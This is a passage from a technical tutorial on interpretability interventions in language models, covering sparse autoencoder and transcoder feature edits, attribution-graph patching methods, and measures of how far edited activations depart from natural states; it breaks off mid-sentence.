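A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to rebuild an activation from a few features at a time. Its encoder gives every feature a score, and a selection rule sets most scores to zero. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps those above each feature's own threshold. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation x as

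x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a feature's direction, with length 1, each f is the amount of that feature, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the dictionary failed to rebuild. In SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-70M with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, the error still accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

The standard edit has four steps: encode x, change the amount of feature i from fᵢ to a chosen value c, decode, and add the error back. Everything except the change cancels:

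x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)vᵢ

For example, suppose x is (4, 3) and the dictionary reconstructs it as 3.8 of a feature along (1, 0) plus 2.5 of one along (0, 1). The error is then (0.2, 0.5).

| Edit | Error added back | Error left out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 set to 3.8, its own value | (4, 3) | (3.8, 2.5) |
| Feature 1 set to 0 | (0.2, 3) | (0, 2.5) |

Without the error term, the edit fails the identity test in the first row, and any change in the output could come from the imperfect copy rather than the feature. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream, the model's performance dropped severely, though removing them from MLP and attention outputs did less harm.

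Keeping the error can also leave part of a concept behind, as with the 0.2 of the first direction that remains in the second row. If the error contains enough of a concept, zeroing the concept's feature won't remove the concept. But Marks and colleagues found that removing a few features destroyed Pythia-70M's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, even with every error left in place.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid the identity problem differently. They leave the error out of both runs and compare the reconstruction with and without the feature. The difference comes only from the feature, but it is measured in a network that runs on reconstructions instead of the original activations.

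### Features that write to several layers

An SAE describes an activation, whereas a transcoder describes a computation. It reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through sparse features, so a researcher can trace one feature's effect on another without going through the neurons in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The prediction for the third layer is therefore

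ŷ₃ = D₁→₃a₁ + D₂→₃a₂ + D₃→₃a₃

where a₁ lists the activations of the features that read layer 1, and the matrix D₁→₃ holds what those features write to layer 3.

They trained these dictionaries on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest dictionary for the small model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A dictionary of 30 million features for Haiku had an error of 21.7%.

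A replacement model uses the features in place of the MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These were all prompts that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which adds the errors back as constants and freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation. An attribution graph shows this local model's active features, input tokens, errors and output logits as nodes, and the direct effects between them as arrows.

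The local model is built to reproduce the original run exactly, so passing the identity test isn't evidence that it works in the same way as the original. The errors can also hide the explanation. In the graph for a scrambled request to write malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

Cross-layer features make graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph hides this interaction even if it occurs in the original model.

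### Counting a feature twice

Collapsing the steps causes problems when someone edits the feature. Suppose feature A adds 1 to the stream at each of two layers, but the second layer adds its 1 only because it reads the 1 from the first. The dictionary records both contributions but doesn't show that the first causes the second.

| Run | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
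| Subtract 1 at both layers while the model recomputes | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| Subtract 1 from both recorded outputs | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the first subtraction already keeps the second layer from adding its 1, so the second subtraction removes that 1 again. If the second layer had produced its 1 independently, both methods would have given 0. The error grows with the number of layers. If five layers each copied what the previous one added, subtracting 1 at every layer would take the sum from 5 to −10.

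Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, the method in the last row. They take the MLP outputs from an unedited run, change the feature's contribution at each layer in a chosen range, and clamp the outputs in that range to these edited values. MLPs after that range compute normally. As in path patching, the clamped components can't respond to the edit.

Constrained patching therefore leaves out indirect effects within the range of patched layers. Suppose layer 2 also contains a feature B, which adds 3 whenever A's contribution from layer 1 is present. The unedited sum is then 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. Constrained patching over both layers removes A's two contributions and gives 3, because the recorded output of layer 2 still includes the 3 from B. In the edited run, B is active without A, which never happens in unedited runs of this small model.

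Ending the range at layer 1 would let layer 2 respond, but would also leave in place anything A contributes to layer 2 independently. Extending the range can capture more of what the feature writes, but it also suppresses more of the response. A range that covers every layer clamps every MLP output, so the experiment no longer tests how the MLPs respond.

One of their prompts illustrates the trade-off. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its features for "Analytics" work mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond, such as one for saying "DA". The effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore level off as the range approaches layer 13 and shrink as the range extends further. For each group of features, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range that lowered the answer's logit the most, which makes it easier to confirm an effect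 but harder to say how large it is.

The alternative is iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range from the edited stream. In the example, B reads 0 and switches off, so the sum falls from 5 to 0. This includes knock-on effects, but only those the dictionary predicts. The error term cannot change in response to the edit, and mistakes build up with repeated encoding and decoding. Many features may also change at once, which makes iterative patching a less precise test of one arrow in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for that purpose.

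### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph divides each feature's input into separate contributions, which only works if the contributions add up. Attention prevents this because a feature can affect both what a head copies and how strongly the head attends to each position. Normalisation prevents it too, since every feature affects the shared divisor. When the attention weights and the divisor stay at their recorded values, each direct effect becomes a simple product:

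effect of feature s on feature t = (activation of s) × (fixed weight from s to t)

For example, a source with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. The sum of these contributions is the input to feature t before its threshold is applied.

The graph then shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that token. For example, Haiku uses induction, the copying behaviour described earlier, to continue "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally" token, but not that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

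The same happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

Ameisen and colleagues froze attention patterns both in the graph and in the edited runs used to test it, so a feature that matters only because it directs attention would have no effect in either.

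Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied part of what was missing. A head's score for a pair of positions, before the softmax, is the product of the stream at the query position, a fixed matrix W, and the stream at the key position. If an SAE writes each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

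score = Σ aᵢbⱼ(vᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ is the amount of feature i at the query position, and bⱼ is the amount of feature j at the key position. For example, amounts of 2 and 3 with a match of 0.5 would contribute 3 to the score. The method also measures how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, which identifies the heads whose scores need explaining.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features down and then below zero, but only in the attention-score computations of roughly 3–10% of the heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

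They needed less than half as many heads for this effect when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when their patterns aren't frozen, as in the self-repair discussed earlier. In the multiple-choice case, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Weakening those features on B and adding them to another option shifted the answer.

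This method explains individual attention scores but not how they combine in the softmax. The softmax normalizes scores across all positions, so a head may attend to one token because its score is high or because the others are low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Their graphs also lose some of the simplicity of transcoders, because they use SAEs on the residual stream and effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear.

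### How well the graph predicts an edit

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs on 20 prompts by ablating every feature and measuring how much each downstream feature changed. They applied constrained patching to the layer that the feature reads and the next two. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graph was fairly good at identifying which effects were large. The correlation doesn't test the sign of the effects, because the researchers used absolute values, and it is only a weak test of their exact size.

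Part of the agreement is also built in, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. With attention frozen, a direct effect in the graph uses nearly the same fixed weights as the real model, so the experiment was almost certain to confirm it. If the graph shows feature A activating B, which activates C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically. The informative test is whether C and the output also change.

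They ran a broader test by making the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then comparing how the activations of each responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with each other. If the predicted change p has the same length as the real change r,

|p − r|² ÷ |r|² = 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

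The prediction could therefore have the right length but point about 37 degrees away from the real change. A perfect prediction would have an error of 0, and predicting no change would give an error of 1.

The errors grew over later layers. The direction of the predicted change became gradually less accurate, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects a few layers away than for the effect of an early feature on the final answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors. In the original model, a large edit raises the divisor, which reduces the edit's effect. Freezing the divisor prevents this reduction. The test froze attention in both models, so the figures don't include errors from differences in where heads attend.

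### Why researchers steer below zero

Setting a feature to 0 often leaves the model's answer unchanged, even when the feature has an important role in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to −1 times their original value instead, and sometimes use a larger negative multiple. They suspect that their edits capture only part of the relevant mechanism.

Their other results suggest that some of the rest may be in the error term, which the edit leaves in place. The feature may also write to layers outside the patching range, or other features may have similar effects. For the acronym, the group for saying "D" contained six features, while the group for saying "A" in second place contained only one. Steering that feature by −1 had little effect on the answer, but steering it by −5 did affect it.

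Suppose a concept adds 10 to a logit, and the edited features supply 6 of that. Setting the features to 0 leaves 4. Multiplying them by −1 subtracts 12 and leaves −2. The second edit is more likely to change the answer, but such a change doesn't show that the features were necessary, because the edit also cancels the 4 supplied by parts of the mechanism that the researcher didn't identify.

A factor of −1 also always gives an active feature an unnatural value, because these features are never negative on real inputs. The resulting activation might still be close to a natural one if other features can produce the same vector, but the dictionary doesn't guarantee this.

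Such edits can still separate parts of a computation. Haiku answers "36+59=" with 95, and its graph shows one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route weakened, the size routes stayed mostly intact, and the answer became 98. The model would give this answer if it kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so they warn against reading much into the exact digits.

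### Small edits that change the selection

An attribution graph usually includes only the features that were active before the edit, but an edit can switch others on. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on five public pairs of TopK SAEs, trained on neighbouring layers of Pythia models with 70 million or 160 million parameters. Li zeroed each active feature at 512 text positions, recomputed the next layer exactly, and encoded the result. The set of active features at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases.

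A small edit can change which features are active because some inactive features lie just below the cutoff. Suppose two features score 1.00 and 0.99, and only the first is selected. An edit that lowers the first score by 0.02 changes the first feature's amount from 1.00 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 0.99. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature amounts. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where features increase gradually from zero, such features accounted for only 5%.

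Li corrects this by predicting the change in every score, including those of inactive features, and then applying the selection rule again. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted feature amounts from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

Although the new method predicted the features more accurately, it was worse at predicting the model's output. Li wrote both sets of predicted features back into Pythia-70M, keeping the error term from before the edit, and tested them on subject–verb agreement. Across 4,893 interventions, the average error in the predicted change of the logit difference was 0.285 with the new method, 0.146 with the old one, and 0.237 when predicting no change.

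This happens because the features, the constant and the error always add up to the activation. If the directions in the example above are at right angles, swapping one feature for the other changes the reconstruction by about 1.4, even if the activation has barely moved. In a real run, the error changes in the opposite direction and cancels most of this. Freezing the error while updating the features prevents that cancellation, so the three terms no longer add up to the activation.

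Adding back the error is therefore safe when a researcher changes one feature and leaves the others unchanged, but riskier when the other features are recomputed, as in iterative patching. Li tested only TopK and ReLU SAEs, and ran the output test on one task and one pair of layers. JumpReLU features also jump when they cross their thresholds, so the same problem could affect cross-layer transcoders, but this test doesn't show how much.

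A related result supports using the full residual stream when an effect passes through several layers. Li predicted a change across two blocks with an error of 0.053. When the change was converted into features halfway, the error rose to 0.884 with the old method and 0.999 with the new one.

### Edits outside the observed activations

Researchers often choose features that are active when the model behaves in a certain way. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines what this reveals about the effect of an edit. Differences between the activations on the observed prompts span a limited set of directions. If an edit moves the activation in some other direction, two networks could agree on every observed prompt and still respond differently to the edit, like the small networks with and without the silent unit H.

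Guo and colleagues tested four models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B) with one SAE each, and grouped the prompts by task, answer and length. The median share of a steering edit that lay outside the span of the observed activations was close to 1. However, no group had more than 11 prompts, which can span at most 10 dimensions. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional stream, a random direction would have about 99% of its length outside such a span. The result therefore shows that activations from a few prompts aren't enough to predict the effect of steering, but not that steering leaves the full range of activations on ordinary text. Testing that requires the distance measures in the next section.

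A researcher with access to the model can use the gradient, rather than observed activations, to measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues compared gradient predictions with those of a linear probe fitted to the activations. When they ablated single features, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of the cases with a nonzero effect, and the probe did so in 17–35%. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage because it used only the last token and often predicted no effect, which they counted as wrong.

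The gradient was still useful for predicting the effect of steering a feature to its highest observed activation. At five times that level, the prediction was off by more than half the size of the real effect for most features. Strong steering therefore needs to be tested separately, even if small edits have behaved as expected.

### Which features change behaviour

Features that respond to the same concept can have different effects when suppressed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary research notes, describes two features that both responded to green. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. When the model was asked for the hex code of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

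The two features differed in which later features they connected to. The weight of a connection depends on how well the first feature's output matches the second feature's input, but many large weights link features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. Such weights have no effect when the model processes ordinary text, so the researchers multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together. The interfering weights might still have an effect when a clamp switches on a feature that would normally be off.

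They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored each ranking from 0, if the right feature came first, to 1, if it came last. When Claude was given examples of text that activated the features, the average score was 0.457, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes and its downstream connections lowered the average to 0.355. With only ten groups, this is weak evidence that the connections help, and Claude still often ranked the wrong feature first.

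Ablating a feature by setting it to 0 changes nothing if it is already 0, and some features stay at 0 even when they should be active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model whose true features were known, and found dictionary directions that closely matched 22 of them. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matches stayed inactive when the true feature was present, compared with 2 in a well-trained one. In GPT-2 small, one of seven matches also stayed inactive when it should have been active.

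In the good SAE, this happened because the toy model sometimes stores two features in opposite directions along the same line, and Bal's matching ignored the sign. A dictionary feature for one of them therefore counts as a match for both, but activates only for that one. Steering along its direction still strongly affected the other, so an ablation with no effect doesn't show that a direction is unused. If a large model stores two concepts this way, multiplying one by −1 would add the other, so negative steering could change the output through a concept the researcher never meant to introduce.

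A feature may consistently matter to a model's output but affect it differently in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues used three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, to remove the same features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compare the resulting changes in all the output logits. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as the country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions, while the effects of features involved in copying or following rules from the prompt were mostly scattered.

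This is reasonable behaviour for a feature that helps copy a word, because removing it should affect whichever word the prompt contains. But the average effect over many prompts could then be close to zero even if the feature is essential in each one. For such features, researchers need to measure the effect on each prompt's correct answer before averaging.

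## Measuring and reducing the departure from natural states

A researcher can check how far an edit moved the network from its natural states and whether that departure affects the claim being tested. The first checks below only require rerunning the code, while later ones need a large sample of natural activations or specially written inputs.

### Start with an edit that changes nothing

The identity test writes back the value a variable already has, and it should use the same code as the real experiment. In distributed alignment search, this means using the base input as its own source, so that the rotation and its inverse both run. For a dictionary feature, it means setting the feature to its current amount. The test catches edits at the wrong layer or token, a faulty inverse, and a missing error term.

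The identity test can't catch mistakes that arise only when two inputs differ. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. The library patches between a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. If the answers differ in length, it copies activations position by position until the shorter one ends. The tenth token of one answer therefore receives the activation from the tenth token of the other, whatever the two words are. The identity test would still pass, because an answer always lines up with itself.

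### Three ways to measure distance

L2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. A reported L2 distance means little unless the researcher names the reference point. In the small network with A = x and B = 2A, setting A to 3 while freezing B at 2 in the run with x = 1 produces the edited state (3, 2). This state is 2 away from the unedited state (1, 2), which gives the size of the edit. It is 4 away from (3, 6), the natural state with the intended value of A, and 1.79 away from (1.4, 2.8), the nearest natural state.

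Mahalanobis distance takes into account how the natural states vary:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the state, μ is the mean of the natural states, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and B is 2A plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| State (A, B) | L2 distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
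|---|---|---|
| (6, 12) | 8.9 | 4 |
| (3, 2) | 2.2 | 40 |

The first state has unusually large values but keeps the relation between them. In the second state, A and B are each only one standard deviation from their means, but together they break the relation by 40 standard deviations. Mahalanobis distance detects this break only because the relation is linear. If the natural states formed a circle, the centre would have a distance of 0 even though no input produces it.

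Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) measures how far a set of edited states is from a set of natural ones. For sets of equal size, each edited state is paired with a different natural one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, and that average is the EMD. Suppose the natural states of neurons A and B are (1, 2) and (3, 6), and patching B between them gives (1, 6) and (3, 2). The best pairing moves each state by 2, so the EMD is 2. Comparing each neuron separately would show no change, because A is still 1 or 3 and B is still 2 or 6.

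Because EMD is an average, it is the same whether every state is off by 1 or one in a hundred is off by 100. It also doesn't depend on which run a state belongs to. If an edit swapped the complete states of two runs, the EMD would be 0, although each state might now contradict the rest of its run.

### Departures in three common methods

Grant and colleagues measured the EMD for three kinds of intervention, using all the dimensions of the residual stream. As a baseline, they used the same method to compare the natural sample with the natural vectors that the edits were meant to approximate.

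| Intervention | Model | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a mean difference between two conditions | Llama 3 8B Instruct, each layer | 100 contexts, four token positions |
| Replacing an activation with its autoencoder reconstruction | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 vectors |
| Boundless distributed alignment search | A 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model | 1,000 vectors |

The edited states were farther from the natural ones than the baseline was in all three cases. The mean-difference experiment replicated work by Feng and Steinhardt on how models track which attribute belongs to which entity. The mean-difference method and alignment search both achieve high accuracy on the behaviour they target, so a successful edit does not guarantee a natural state.

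In the autoencoder test, Grant and colleagues replaced each activation with its reconstruction without changing any feature, so they measured only the dictionary's error. An edit that adds this error back would show no departure in the same test. The result doesn't establish whether changing a feature takes the model outside its natural states.

A baseline is necessary because even two samples of natural states have a positive earth mover's distance (EMD), which can be large in many dimensions. If activations had 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, two random states would be about √8,192 = 90.5 apart. Shifting every state in one sample by a distance of 5 would raise that only to about 90.6. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so the problem is less severe, but comparing each edited state with its own unedited counterpart is still more sensitive.

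Grant and colleagues chose layer 10 for their mean-difference plot because it had the lowest EMD, but noted that EMD didn't always match how divergent the plots looked. They also used local measures such as local PCA distance, which takes the natural states nearest to an edited one, finds the few directions in which they mainly vary, and measures how much of the edit lies outside those directions. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this would detect an edited state at the centre of a circle of natural states.

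### Why a fixed cut-off of 2 fails

Nadaf's library turns the advice to report divergence into an automatic check. It fits a mean and covariance matrix for each attention or MLP component on clean inputs, then flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a default threshold of 2. Nadaf describes this distance as being in units of standard deviation, but the rule that few values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean applies to single numbers, not to activation vectors.

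For a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages d, so a typical state is about √d from the mean.

| Dimensions | Typical distance | Ordinary states beyond 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 94.7% |
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 27.7 | Practically all |
| 4,096 (the Skywork reward model Nadaf tested) | 64 | Practically all |

Nadaf's formula doesn't divide by √d, and the page for the *reward-lens* package doesn't mention doing so. If the code follows the formula, the check will flag almost every unedited activation in an 8-billion-parameter model.

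Dividing by √d would fix the false alarms but make a cut-off of 2 far too lenient. A typical state would then score 1, and a score of 2 would correspond to an unscaled distance of 128. An edit along a single direction would have to move a typical activation by about 111 standard deviations to reach that score. A shift of 10 standard deviations, which is extreme for a feature, would raise the unscaled distance only from 64 to 64.8. Ordinary states already vary by about 0.7, so the check would probably miss it.

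Another problem is that the covariance matrix can't be inverted if there are fewer activations than dimensions, and Nadaf's evaluation data contain only about 1,390 answers. LM-Polygraph, a library that estimates how uncertain language models are, handles such cases in its Mahalanobis distance code by adding a small constant to the matrix. This makes the inverse computable, but it assigns almost no variance to directions that happened not to vary in the sample. If the constant is 0.000001, a harmless shift of 0.01 in such a direction counts as 10 standard deviations.

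A safer threshold comes from natural activations held out when fitting the covariance matrix. For example, a researcher could flag any edit whose distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the held-out activations' distances. It also helps to measure the edited feature on its own, because a cut-off of two or three standard deviations makes sense for a single feature.

Another LM-Polygraph estimator, following Ren and colleagues (2023), subtracts the distance to a broad background dataset. This helps show whether a text belongs to a particular domain. It is less suitable for edits, because a state unlike any natural text could be far from both datasets, and the two distances would partly cancel.

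Nadaf's library labels a flagged patch's divergence harmless if the patch changes the score by less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and pernicious otherwise. Its reliability score is 1 minus the share of components with pernicious divergence. If the library flags nearly every activation, the reliability score depends only on how many components have large effects. With 64 components, 20 large effects would then lower it to 0.69, below the library's warning level of 0.7, even if every patch were natural.

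Nadaf reports no results from the divergence check, but one patching result suggests where it would be useful. For one pair of answers in the helpfulness category, replacing the first MLP's output changed the Skywork model's score by 30.31, while the average score difference between answers in that category was 6.4. Nadaf attributes the large change to early layers doing work that nothing later can replace. But the replacement output came from the other answer, so if the patch had left the model in a natural state, the score should have changed by roughly the difference between the two answers. A change almost five times the average difference suggests that the later layers were reacting to a mismatch between one answer's words and the other's MLP output. Alternatively, this pair may have had an unusually large score difference, or later components may normally cancel much of the first MLP's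 effect.

### Units that become active only after the edit

Grant and colleagues suggest auditing individual units. The researcher records each unit's activity on a large set of natural inputs, lists the units that are active only in the edited run, and clamps them to see whether the effect disappears. This check can find problems that distance measures miss, because even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway.

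The sample of natural states has to be large. A unit that is active on one natural state in a thousand has a 37% chance of never being active in a sample of 1,000. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so a sample that size could make many ordinary but rarely active neurons look suspicious.

An on-off audit also misses units that are always active but reach abnormal values. Suppose the extra unit in the small network were H = ReLU(2A − B + 1). On natural inputs it would always be 1, and in the state (3, 2) it would be 5. Recording each unit's natural range would reveal the abnormal value. Ranges also work better for models whose MLPs use smooth activation functions, because their neurons are rarely exactly zero. Neither audit detects a new combination of values that are each within their unit's natural range.

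### Varying the strength of the edit

Next, the researcher repeats the edit at several strengths and marks the largest value the variable takes on natural inputs. A sudden bend in the response, or an effect that appears only beyond that value, is a reason to suspect a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues point out that some published experiments multiply features by as much as 15, well beyond where results from smaller edits can be assumed to hold.

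A linear response to an edit is reassuring only if the computation after the edit could have made it nonlinear. Nadaf added concept directions, such as one for agreement, to a reward model's activations at six strengths between −2 and 2. On the Skywork model, the score changed linearly with strength, which Nadaf takes as strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. By default, however, the library adds the direction at the final layer, where only normalisation and a linear readout remain, so a small edit must produce a nearly linear response whatever the direction represents.

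The reported slopes support this explanation. For agreement, the slope was 1.002 and the cosine similarity with the readout direction was 0.340, a ratio of 2.95. The ratios for the other five concepts were between 2.82 and 2.93. The slopes therefore contain almost no information beyond the cosine similarities, which the library can calculate without any intervention.

### Repeating the edit in other contexts

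A departure may change behaviour only in some contexts, so Grant and colleagues give a procedure for testing it in many contexts. The procedure projects the edited state onto the local directions of natural variation and treats the difference v between the edited and projected states as the departure. It then adds v to many other natural states and classifies v as harmless if the output never changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

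In the small network with H = ReLU(2A − B − 1), the edited state (3, 2) projects to (1.4, 2.8), so v is (1.6, −0.8). Adding v to any natural state raises the output by 3.8, of which 3 comes from H, and the procedure correctly classifies v as harmful. Without H, v still raises the output by 0.8, because A rises by more than B falls. The procedure would still classify v as harmful at any tolerance below 0.8, even though the network has no hidden pathway. A harmful classification therefore shows that the departure affects the output, but the unit audit is still needed to find out how.

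The choice of test states also limits the procedure. If a departure matters only in code and all the test states come from prose, the procedure will wrongly classify it as harmless. Grant and colleagues describe the procedure as an approximation, especially where such dormant changes are likely.

### Comparing with a natural input

The last check compares the edited run with a run on an unedited input that has the values the edit was meant to produce. If a patch is meant to change the landmark in a prompt from the Colosseum to the Louvre while keeping the question the same, the unedited input is that question about the Louvre. The researcher compares the two runs' answers and their activations after the patch. If the answers match but the activations don't, the edited run may have computed the answer differently.

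Some differences between the edited and natural runs are unavoidable because the two texts contain different words, and activations at earlier tokens in the edited run still represent the old landmark. A second natural prompt about the Louvre, worded differently, shows how much variation to expect. If no input has the intended combination of values, the comparison is impossible, but the researcher has still learned that the intervention separates variables that always occur together.

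### Moving an edited state back

One remedy is to project the edited state onto the natural states. Grant and colleagues discuss projection onto the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of natural states, and onto a local subspace:

projected state = μ + QQᵀ(edited state − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the nearest natural states, and the columns of Q are the main directions in which they vary. In the small network, both methods turn (3, 2) into (1.4, 2.8), provided the natural sample extends to both sides of that point. This restores B = 2A but moves A away from its intended value of 3. The experiment now tests a different change, so the researcher has to measure the variable again after projection.

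The convex hull also contains states that no input produces, such as the centre of a circle when the natural states lie on its circumference. When natural states lie on a curve, it is better to move along the curve than in a straight line. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), a straight line gives (0.5, 0.5), while moving along the unit circle gives about (0.71, 0.71). A local subspace approximates the curve if the neighbours that define it are close enough, but this requires many natural states in each region.

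Projection can also damage natural states. The hull of 1,000 activations from a 4,096-dimensional stream has at most 999 dimensions, so almost any new natural activation will lie outside it. Researchers can get a baseline for this damage by projecting unedited activations and checking whether the model still behaves normally.

### Moving coupled variables together

Instead of correcting the state afterwards, one can choose an edit that moves related variables by the amount they usually change together. Suppose the feature's value is w·h, where w is a reading direction and h the activation. Among all edits that set this value to c, the one with the smallest Mahalanobis length is

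h′ = h + (c − w·h) Σw ÷ (wᵀΣw)

With the covariance matrix from the earlier example, raising A by 2 also raises B by 4. The run with x = 1 moves from (1, 2) to (3, 6), a natural state.

Covariance doesn't show which variable causes the other, so the same formula moves A when the researcher edits B. Raising B from 2 to 6 takes A from 1 to almost 3, and the output becomes about 9. With an ordinary intervention on B, A would have stayed at 1 and the output would have been 7. The formula estimates what usually accompanies B = 6, but do(B = 6) is meant to isolate the effect of setting B. To support a causal claim about B, the edit should change only the variables that B affects, and the network already recomputes those unless the researcher freezes them.

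Another approach edits only part of the state and takes the new values from natural runs that match the rest. To test B while A stays at 1, the researcher takes values of B from other inputs where A is about 1. If B is 2A plus a little noise, these values will be close to 2, and the experiment tests only the variation in B that A does not determine. If B is exactly 2A, the only available value is 2, and the edit does nothing. Matching also quickly becomes impractical as the number of properties to match grows. If inputs must agree on ten independent properties, each equally likely to be yes or no, only about one in 1,024 will match.

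### Training an alignment to stay close

Alignment search offers a third option, because the researcher can choose a subspace in which swaps produce fairly natural states. Grant and colleagues train the alignment with a counterfactual latent loss, which they take from Grant's earlier work. The target, h_CL, is the average of natural activations whose variables have the values that the edit should produce. For an edited activation ĥ, the loss is

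L_CL = ½|ĥ − h_CL|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. If ĥ is (4, 3) and h_CL is (3, 4), the loss is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, compared with −0.5 for a perfect match. Researchers can weight this loss and add it to the usual loss for predicting the right output.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, small weights reduced EMD while interchange intervention accuracy stayed the same or possibly improved. The task used continuous values, so few inputs in the dataset had exactly the right combination. Grant and colleagues therefore had to generate a suitable token sequence for each intervention.

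They then tested a version that applies the loss only to the subspaces for the causal variables. The data had 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes, one for each combination of a feature with two values and a feature with five. (The paper gives the features variances of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.2, which is impossible, so 0.2 is probably the correlation.) They trained one alignment on the network's outputs and another on the counterfactual latent loss alone.

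| Training loss | EMD along the two features | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
| Counterfactual latent only | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0005 |

An alignment trained without the behavioural loss was at least as accurate as the output-trained one, and its edited states were much closer to natural ones. Part of the difference in EMD may come from how the results were selected, since the output-trained alignment was chosen for its accuracy and the other for its EMD.

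The practical benefit should appear when the alignment meets new data. Grant and colleagues split eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, trained an alignment on each, and tested it on the other. The counterfactual latent loss did better. Across 30 training runs, they fitted

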